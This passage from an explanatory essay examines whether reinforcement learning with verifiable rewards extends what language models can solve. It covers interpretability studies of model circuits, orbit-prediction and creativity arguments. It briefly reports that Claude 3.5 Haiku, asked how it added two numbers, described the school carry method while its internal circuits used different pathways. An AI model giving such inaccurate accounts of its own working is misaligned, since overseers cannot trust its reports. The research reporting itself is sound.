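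To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems with an average accuracy below 5%, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. On the competition, it did so on five of the six hard problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass every test, and the curves crossed there too.

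*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and Zheng, 2026) disagrees about the mathematics. It argues that RLVR makes correct reasoning more common and lucky guesses rarer, and that it can extend the range of problems a model can solve. If so, a fall in pass@k may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses. The hand checks suggest that fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole fall, but they covered only a few dozen problems.

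### Does more training change the result?

Douglas's main reply to Yue and colleagues was that the models they tested had received little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. He regards the computing power used in training as a rough guide to how much new knowledge or ability it adds. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning had taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human.

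Developers have since spent more on reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a single run that used thousands of processors and cost $2.6 million. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tested longer training and reported that it does extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the gain was largest where the starting model was weak.

*AuXSpec* provides a clear example of training that expands the range of problems a model can solve. The task is to turn a description of a program into a precise, checkable statement of what the program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, a model with 27 billion weights solved 85.7% of the test problems before RLVR and 96.3% after it. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved, while the earlier version solved only one that the trained version never did. However, the gap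 between them was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found much less new reach in mathematics and physics. He compared 20 published RLVR models, the largest with 32 billion weights, with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain in single-try accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing** means reaching an answer before the limit on the length of the text.
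- **Reliability** means being right more often among the answers the model finishes.
- **Reach** means solving problems that the other version finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, with losses subtracted from gains.

Where the starting model often hit the length limit, most of the change came from trained models finishing more of their answers. On physics, this accounted for the whole measured gain of a later version of ProRL at the length limit used in its training. Where the starting model had enough space, reliability rose in all 16 cases. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of the 144 successes on physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only about five held up when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

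Yang's results are good evidence that RLVR has mainly made models more dependable in these subjects. His starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, so they may have had less left to gain than the one in *AuXSpec*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of training at different scales, found a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning contributed more directly to single-try accuracy, while pass@k depended more on the scale of pretraining.

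### Why reach can fall while a model learns

A model can learn to solve new problems and still score lower on pass@k if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model. During RLVR, the model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times in a row, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

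They attribute this to RLVR training mostly on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 12.5%, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model favour a few lines of reasoning and use unusual ones less, though other problems might need them. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average single-try accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

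The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model would learn nothing from these under standard GRPO, but their version gives each wrong answer a score of −1, which makes that answer less probable and others more probable. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's.

This weakens the argument from the crossing curves, since a fall in pass@k doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. But the gains were modest. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem competition, a gain of three problems, and roughly matched the base model on three larger benchmarks. The problems called "unsolvable" may also be ones the model is very unlikely to solve. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem per attempt will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time.

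### Reach on long tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that RLVR might extend what a model can do if the model could act in an environment over many turns and learn from the responses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this on programming, tool use, database queries and a game of crossing a grid with holes. When each attempt allowed enough turns, the trained agents beat the originals no matter how many attempts both had.

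The trained agents chose better actions than the originals after a mistake, but not in general. When the researchers put the original and trained versions of one model in the same situation, the trained version made the better choice only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in the grid game. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained version made the better next choice about two-thirds of the time. In programming, it went on to succeed in 38.5% of these cases, compared with 22.9% for the original.

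Getting better at recovering from errors can let an agent complete longer tasks, even if its first choice at each step is no better. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its steps right and can't repair its errors. It will complete a 40-step task 0.013% of the time, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 3%. If it learns to repair nine in ten errors, it will complete the task 45% of the time. On a pass@256 test this looks like a new ability, but the agent has only become more dependable at a task whose steps it could already do.

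The probabilities the models assigned to actions fit this account. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but the trained model assigned its own complete, successful runs a far higher probability than the original did. Pass@k is therefore a poor way to distinguish the two views on long tasks, because enough unreliability can make a task impossible in practice.

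### Building new skills from old ones

Existing benchmarks mix many skills, and nobody knows exactly which of these a model encountered in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does, then used RLVR to train it to apply two functions in a row. If the first removes vowels and the second doubles characters, "rat" becomes "rt" and then "rrtt".

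The tests used functions that had not appeared in these pairs. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though the model had practised only pairs. RLVR on single functions barely improved accuracy on the longer chains. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers to the paired problems didn't help much either, and accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

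More attempts widened the gap between the models, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On chains of five functions, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier benchmarks left little to learn, because the base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% when the model had already learned the game's basic operations. A model that had not learned them failed completely.

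RLVR may have revived a skill that Llama had already learned from nested functions in computer code. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed this possibility in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small network themselves on chains of simple symbol replacements. After RLVR, the network solved new problems that it had rarely solved before RLVR, even with many more attempts. It had learned to merge several replacements into one valid step and reuse the result. In a similar test on logic circuits, Qwen3-4B found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before the further training.

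Other experiments show that this kind of learning needs earlier examples to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), even when a model could do each part, RLVR on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen examples of two-part chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RLVR alone left a model below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A short course of worked examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and RLVR then raised it to about 50%.

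*Select and Improve* presents its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, but how RLVR works may reconcile them. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, which it sometimes got right, so RLVR had correct answers to reward. A model that starts with longer chains may not produce any correct answers.

These experiments are evidence against the strong form of the missing-ingredient view, at least for combining known operations. The models could perform the separate operations but usually couldn't combine them until ordinary training taught them to. The experiments are also evidence against a simple version of the robustness view, since practicing the operations separately did not teach the models to combine them. All the experiments used artificial tasks and small models, so they show that RLVR can add a skill, but not how often it does so in commercial systems.

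### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far RLVR generalises in mathematics, using three categories of problem adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, compositional problems combine skills the model learned separately, and transformative problems require a different method. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems at a time.

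Exploratory generalisation was the strongest kind. After training on easier logic puzzles, the model's accuracy on harder ones rose by 53 percentage points. In geometry the gain was only 8 points, and accuracy on the hardest problems about common factors stayed at 3%, even when the training included fairly hard ones.

The compositional results were much weaker. The model often became good at both skills, but in most cases it improved little or not at all on problems that needed them together. Yuan and colleagues note that the training included no combined problems, so nothing rewarded combining the skills. Their own model also failed when they trained it only on single functions. In both studies, RLVR on separate skills didn't teach the model to combine them, though RLVR can teach this directly. People often combine skills they learned separately, so models' need for specific training in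 this may still be a difference from human learning.

On transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero. In one example, the model learns to count the words it can make from a few letters by listing cases. The test then asks how many words of length n it can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases becomes impractical as n grows, but a short solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

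Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a skill that further training fails to produce. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easier variants that the old method could still solve. But the training rewarded only the familiar method and gave the model no practice in changing methods, so the experiment didn't test whether RLVR could teach a model to notice when a method is failing and look for another. Training on a familiar method can even make a model less likely to change methods. On matrix rank, the model solved about 70% of the transformative problems before RLVR and about 40% after.

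## What do the models' inner workings show?

Suppose two networks each get 95% of three-digit additions right. One has a general procedure, adding digits and carrying, but sometimes gets a carry wrong. The other has thousands of special-case rules that together cover most sums. The robustness view would be right about the first network, which only needs to carry more reliably. The second lacks a general method, and each new rule would fix only the sums it covers.

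Test scores can't show whether a network has a general procedure that sometimes fails or no such procedure. Repeated runs are also inconclusive, because a general procedure can fail on the same sum every time. Rewording the problem provides some evidence, but examining how the network computes its answers is more direct.

### How researchers look inside

The layers of an LLM consist mainly of attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons, which process the information gathered at each word. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or "ends in 5". They also look for circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task together. A feature can be present without affecting the answer, so researchers test for an effect. They switch a component off, or replace its activity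 with activity recorded on a different prompt (called patching), and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in an LLM usually have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to trace which features led to an answer, then tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

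One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences or identified the state first. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state to find the capital, and this step worked for another state too. But the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route.

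Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, though the new features had to be six times as active as normal. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that the proportion of neurons that serve several languages rises across generations of models, and that disabling these neurons does disproportionate harm.

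The same study looked for planning, an ability that critics such as Bouchard think LLMs lack in its more complex forms. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model started the new line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

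Not every model plans rhymes this way. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for information about the rhyme in the models' internal activity. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model clearly held more of this information at the line break than at the next word. In Gemma 3, that difference grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that even larger models did little planning at the start of the second line and turned to the rhyme only near its end.

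Planning one rhyme is much simpler than planning a project, but the ability seems to appear as networks of the same kind grow, as the robustness view would predict. Researchers do not know how much of an LLM's reasoning relies on such mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the computation. They found planned words in about half of the poems.

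### Symbols that nobody built in

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs reusable parts in a definite structure. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete another. After "pen fox pen" and "cup sky cup", for instance, "rug bee" should continue with "rug". The words are arbitrary, so associations between them don't help. The model was right 95% of the time, using three groups of attention heads:

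1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and label them by role, as A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the labels in the earlier examples to predict which label comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that label in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

To check that the labels were real, the researchers compared prompts containing examples such as "pen fox pen" and "fox pen pen". The final "pen" has role A in the first example and role B in the second. Copying the heads' activity at that word from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer required by the pattern it was copied from. Since the word was the same in both, the activity must have carried its role. Disabling the most influential heads soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling the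 least influential heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

The robustness view requires only that the structure is there, even if Fodor and Pylyshyn would call it a mere implementation of the older theory. Llama learned these labels in training, without anyone building them in.

The labels kept some information about the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why an LLM's reasoning varies with the subject matter, as human reasoning does. Their task was also very simple, and they traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the study doesn't show what went wrong in the other 5%.

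Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such labels form. They trained small networks, with fewer than 100 million weights, on the same kind of puzzle. They altered the activity that represents a word's role and counted how often the network switched to the answer the other pattern requires. A network that relies on role labels should switch nearly every time.

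| Training data | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 50 different words, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

The researchers took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy, so networks with similar scores were solving the puzzle in different ways. In some training sets, each word appeared in only one role. Networks that learned from 100 such words did well on ordinary tests but failed when the researchers reversed the roles, while networks with larger vocabularies passed both tests.

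Networks trained on more varied data developed the labels. Small-vocabulary networks also developed them eventually, when training continued long after they had mastered the task. The kind of network mattered much less, and even a plain one without attention developed them. This is evidence against the strong form of the missing-ingredient view, which holds that the flaw lies in LLMs as such. But the small networks reproduced only part of Llama's circuit. They labelled the words in a similar way, then applied the pattern by a different method.

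### Arithmetic from many small rules

The best evidence for special-case rules comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older models answered problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any working. In Llama 3 8B, patching identified a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the answers.

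Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but each rule that applies makes 158 more probable, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

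The researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. In one respect this looks like unreliability, since the right answer had some support but too little. However, the support is the same each time the model sees the same problem, so the mistakes may reflect a consistent blind spot.

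Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carry-the-1 method taught in schools.

But a rule like this can apply in very different contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references, where Haiku had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku had learned a fact about last digits and reused it across these tasks, much as people reuse the addition table they memorised at school.

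These findings concern small numbers that the model reads as single units and adds in one step. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of leading commercial models, so researchers look for traces of a method in their errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested such models on long additions, and all of them did badly as the numbers grew. Most of their errors came from lining up the digits wrongly or getting a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying a 1 when the digits added up to 9. These two mistakes made up 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

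The carrying errors largely fitted the simple formula for compounding errors, in which each borderline carry has the same independent chance of going wrong. This is what a general procedure with occasional slips would produce. The alignment errors were more systematic, often recurring at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because of how the models divide numbers into fragments.

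In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a formula for how errors accumulate fitted two models' results on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro. It fitted Gemini Pro's results too once the researchers prompted the model to split the numbers into digits and follow a set algorithm. They suspect that Gemini Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it could follow a general procedure but didn't do so consistently without being told to.

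### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately, and Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns such a law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly.

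The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the equation that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, distances and velocities.

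This method shows what a network tends to learn next, and so whether its earlier training taught it something useful for new tasks, but it doesn't trace circuits. Vafa and colleagues found similar results with Othello, a board game. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones, but when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was what their original training rewarded.

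The orbit network had seen only coordinates, but an LLM has read physics textbooks. In a follow-up, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet around its sun and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points. They asked for the other 440 values without saying that the numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed an inverse-square law could have filled in the rest, because each solar system had only one unknown constant. Most of the models' answers were poor. This suggests that the models failed to recognise where a known law applies, but the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025.

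*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replied that the original network had lacked some simple, general assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar and that recent positions matter most. With these built in, a transformer (the kind of network behind LLMs) learned a Newtonian model, though whether it learned this model or another depended on how much of the past path it received. The orbit network was therefore missing an ingredient that a modest design change supplied.

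The orbit experiment also qualifies Li and Webb's conclusion about varied data. In their puzzles, adding words and patterns made shortcuts stop working. Adding solar systems doesn't have that effect, because Kepler's description works in all of them. More data may therefore produce general mechanisms only if the shortcuts fail on some of it.

### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, showed that two networks can behave identically while their inner workings differ greatly. They started with a small network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. They then trained a second network of the same design in the usual way to produce the same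 picture.

The two networks produced effectively identical images of a skull. Inside the Picbreeder network, the pattern was symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate parts corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The conventionally trained network built the two sides separately, and they matched only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the other network it distorted the picture.

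Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind of organisation "fractured" and "entangled". It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. They suspect that LLMs have the same problem and that it hampers generalisation, creativity and learning. If they are right, a model could pass every test and still be hard to build on.

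Their evidence about LLMs is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of counting. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It might have learned a single way of counting, or its training might have covered more cases. The researchers acknowledge that the model's behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

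The conventionally trained network also saw only one picture, so its training did little to encourage a general representation of symmetry in skulls. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would unify its representation. Li and Webb's results suggest it might, since varied examples led their networks to form general labels, but nobody has shown that this happens throughout an LLM.

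### Does a mixture count against the models?

LLMs contain both general circuits and collections of special-case rules, often working on the same question. People also mix the two, so this doesn't show that LLMs lack an ingredient of human thought. Most adults know 6 + 9 by heart but need a procedure for 4,736 + 2,589. In experiments begun by the psychologist Peter Wason, people's success at a logical problem depended on what the problem was about.

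A person who distrusts the answer from a shortcut can work through the sum on paper. Gemini Pro's errors became regular when it followed a written algorithm, but the experimenters had to tell it to do so. Reasoning models now write out their working without being told, so relying on fast rules within a single pass limits them less. The circuit studies don't cover this extended working, because they explain how a model produces a word or two, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

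The evidence counts most against the claim that LLMs only store and retrieve special cases. Haiku's two-step answers and Llama's role labels are counterexamples that the strong form of the missing-ingredient view can't easily explain. But a few circuits in models from 2024 can't show that LLMs have the machinery for nearly every kind of reasoning, which the robustness view requires. If general machinery forms mainly where training makes shortcuts fail, it will have the most gaps where examples are scarce. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be greatest there, at the edge of human knowledge, where a model would need new ideas.

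## Can recombining known ideas amount to original thought?

Some critics think that LLMs cannot have new ideas at all, because they only rearrange what people have already written. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Everything an LLM produces recombines ideas from its training data.
2. People sometimes create concepts that no recombination of earlier ideas contains.
3. LLMs therefore cannot do everything that human thought does.

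If both premises are true, the robustness view is false, because even a model that recombined ideas with perfect reliability would never produce such a concept. But the argument is hard to assess until someone says what counts as recombination.

### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are both new and valuable. She distinguishes three ways of doing it:

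- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Macbeth, for example, describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, such as the sonnet or a theory of molecules, and leaves its rules unchanged.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, which makes new kinds of idea possible. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed that it was one, and this opened up a new branch of chemistry.

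In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploratory creativity to turning off the motorway onto a country road that was already on the map, and transformational creativity to re-routing the motorway. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A girl who compared sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* would deserve credit for the idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. LLMs rarely get this kind of credit, because they were trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether an idea was new to them.

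Boden's account makes the critics' second premise, about transformational creativity, less clear-cut. She sees no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since any change of rule, however small, allows something the old rules did not. She also thinks professional artists and scientists spend the vast majority of their time exploring, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson did. A machine that could only explore might therefore match most people's original work.

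Changing the rules is also the easy part for a computer. Boden describes programs that made random changes to their own rules for drawing pictures, while a person picked out the best results. The hard part was telling the program which results were worth keeping. In 2009 she thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three for computers, because it takes a vast store of knowledge to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. LLMs now have much of that knowledge, which weakens her main reason.

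### Creativity and understanding

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), the mathematician Jeremy Budd and the podcaster Tim Scarfe connect Boden's types to depth of understanding. They argue that surface knowledge is enough for new combinations, which they call "quasi-creativity" at best, but that exploration requires an understanding of the field, and transformation requires an understanding of one's tools that still works outside their usual setting. They put LLMs at the lowest level.

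In their account, an inspired creator understands how the borrowed ideas developed and takes them further, while a derivative one only pieces them together. A forger may copy the *Mona Lisa* perfectly but be hopeless at painting a new portrait. In 1945 the engineer Percy Spencer noticed that the chocolate bar in his pocket had melted while he stood near a radar component. He understood why, and invented the microwave oven. The melting was an accident, but he would have had the same idea if it had happened on another day, whereas a monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance could not do it again.

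Budd and Scarfe cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who measured how easily they could rebuild a text from snippets found on the web. Texts by GPT-4 and other LLMs were easier to rebuild than texts by professional writers and historical figures. This shows that the models' wording was less original, but a text full of stock phrases can still contain a new idea, as many mathematical proofs do.

Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave reasoning models from 2025 a set of visual puzzles based on simple abstract rules. The models solved up to 77.7% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, but when they explained their correct answers, they gave an unintended rule more often than people did. An unintended rule that happens to fit the examples is likely to fail on a new case.

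Budd and Scarfe explain the lack of originality by pointing out that a model could score perfectly in training by memorising the data. On their account, it produces something new only because it fails to memorise perfectly, like a person who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and gets it wrong. This describes pretraining fairly well, but RLVR rewards answers that pass a check, whether or not the reasoning resembles anything in the data. Budd and Scarfe credit AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with exploratory creativity, partly because its training selected for good play in unfamiliar positions. RLVR selects for something similar wherever a program can check the answer, although it has often added little to the range of problems that models can solve.

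Their criterion of understanding also leads to a test. AlphaZero would need retraining if someone changed one rule of chess, while the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen could adapt at once. If LLMs are derivative in the way AlphaZero is, they should fail on tasks where they have nothing similar to copy.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

Budd and Scarfe quote a textbook's statement that neural networks interpolate well within the space of their training data but do not extrapolate well outside it. This sounds like a precise, geometrical version of the critics' argument.

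The usual definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data. If each example is a point on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the band and extrapolates when the point falls outside.

Suppose a model has learned to predict rents from three flats:

- 40 square metres, 1 km from the city centre
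- 100 square metres, 1 km from the centre
- 40 square metres, 9 km from the centre

The hull is a triangle with these flats at its corners. A 60-square-metre flat 3 km out lies inside because it is a weighted average of the three. A 90-square-metre flat 8 km out lies outside, even though the model has seen both larger flats and more distant ones, because it has not seen one that is both large and distant.

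Each extra measurement, such as age or floor, adds a dimension and another way for a new flat to be unusual. With few examples, the hull soon becomes useless. For example, three points in a room form a triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never lie on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same observation about any data with more dimensions than examples.

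More data helps surprisingly little. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in many dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies close to its boundary. Measured along the radius, the outer tenth of a disc contains 19% of its area, but the outer tenth of a 100-dimensional ball contains 99.997% of its volume (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). Nearly every new point is therefore close to the edge, where it can easily lie beyond the existing examples in some direction.

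*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) gives a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point usually falls inside the convex hull of the examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. An LLM represents each word fragment with thousands of numbers, so its representations have thousands of dimensions.

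The same thing happens with real data. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn photographs into lists of 512 numbers. When they looked at only 10 of those numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs, but when they looked at 30, just 1% did.

If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, neural networks extrapolate almost all the time, and often do it well. But this isn't evidence of originality, since an ordinary new photograph of a cat also lies outside the hull.

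The hull is a poor measure of novelty even in two dimensions. If all the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle between two close neighbours is outside the hull, although it is much like what the model has seen. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, although no training point is near it. Critics could define novelty differently, perhaps by distance from the nearest examples. *Over-parameterization* (2022), for instance, finds that image classifiers always have to leave the hull but go only a limited distance beyond it. With any such measure, critics would still need to show that models fail at large distances where people succeed.

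### Stored templates

Thane Ruthenis, who predicts in *A Bear Case* that no known line of progress will lead to AGI, makes a similar objection that doesn't rely on geometry. He thinks an LLM finds the stored template that best matches a problem and fills in the details. People may also start from a template, but they reshape it until it fits the problem.

He compares this to two ways of colouring the area inside a curve: filling it in with a pencil or covering it with ready-made paper shapes. With enough shapes, the collage can come as close to the curve as anyone likes, but a complicated curve requires a far larger collection.

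If Ruthenis is right, unreliability is a symptom of the missing ingredient. Someone with an accurate model of a problem can notice that a strategy is failing and try another, while someone whose model only nearly fits the problem will make mistakes wherever the fit is poor. Unreliable performance is therefore not always evidence for the robustness view.

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum post, calls the same behaviour "sleepwalking". It concedes that people also confuse the situation in front of them with old associations, but suggests that LLMs have only the associations.

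Ruthenis thought the template method might be so inefficient that it would stop improving around the level of GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed that level, so either templates are more efficient than he supposed or models rely on them less. Templates can also be very general. The role labels that Yang and colleagues found in Llama let it complete an ABA pattern with arbitrary words, and at that level of generality it is hard to distinguish filling in a template from applying an abstract rule.

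The objection still yields the useful prediction that LLMs will do badly when the most similar familiar problem suggests the wrong method. The small model trained by Sun and colleagues failed in this way when it kept listing cases, though models with broader training might not.

### Fixed concepts

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) attributes the problem to LLMs' concepts, which he thinks are fixed, partial, and mostly already present in the training data. Someone who understands a concept deeply can find new instances of it, revise it to fit new facts, and work out how new evidence bears on it. A single analogy or correct inference from an LLM would not persuade him that it can do this.

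He gives angular momentum as an example of a truly new concept. "Red and smaller than a microwave" is not one, even if nobody has put those words together before. The angular momentum of a small weight swinging in a circle is its mass times its speed times the circle's radius (mvr). It stays constant unless something twists the system, which is why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms.

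The contrast is a good one, but angular momentum (mvr) is also a combination of familiar quantities. So are mv²r and mvr², although they are not useful in the same way because they change as the skater's arms come in. Physicists had to discover which combination stays constant and how much it explains. The example therefore shows that finding and using the right combination takes understanding, but not that the concept could not be reached by combining known ideas.

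A commenter on the same post used to think LLMs' weakness at learning concepts was a big obstacle to AGI, but no longer does. The commenter suspects that people take weeks or months to absorb a new concept, which would make their advantage over LLMs smaller than it seems.

### Do people do anything else?

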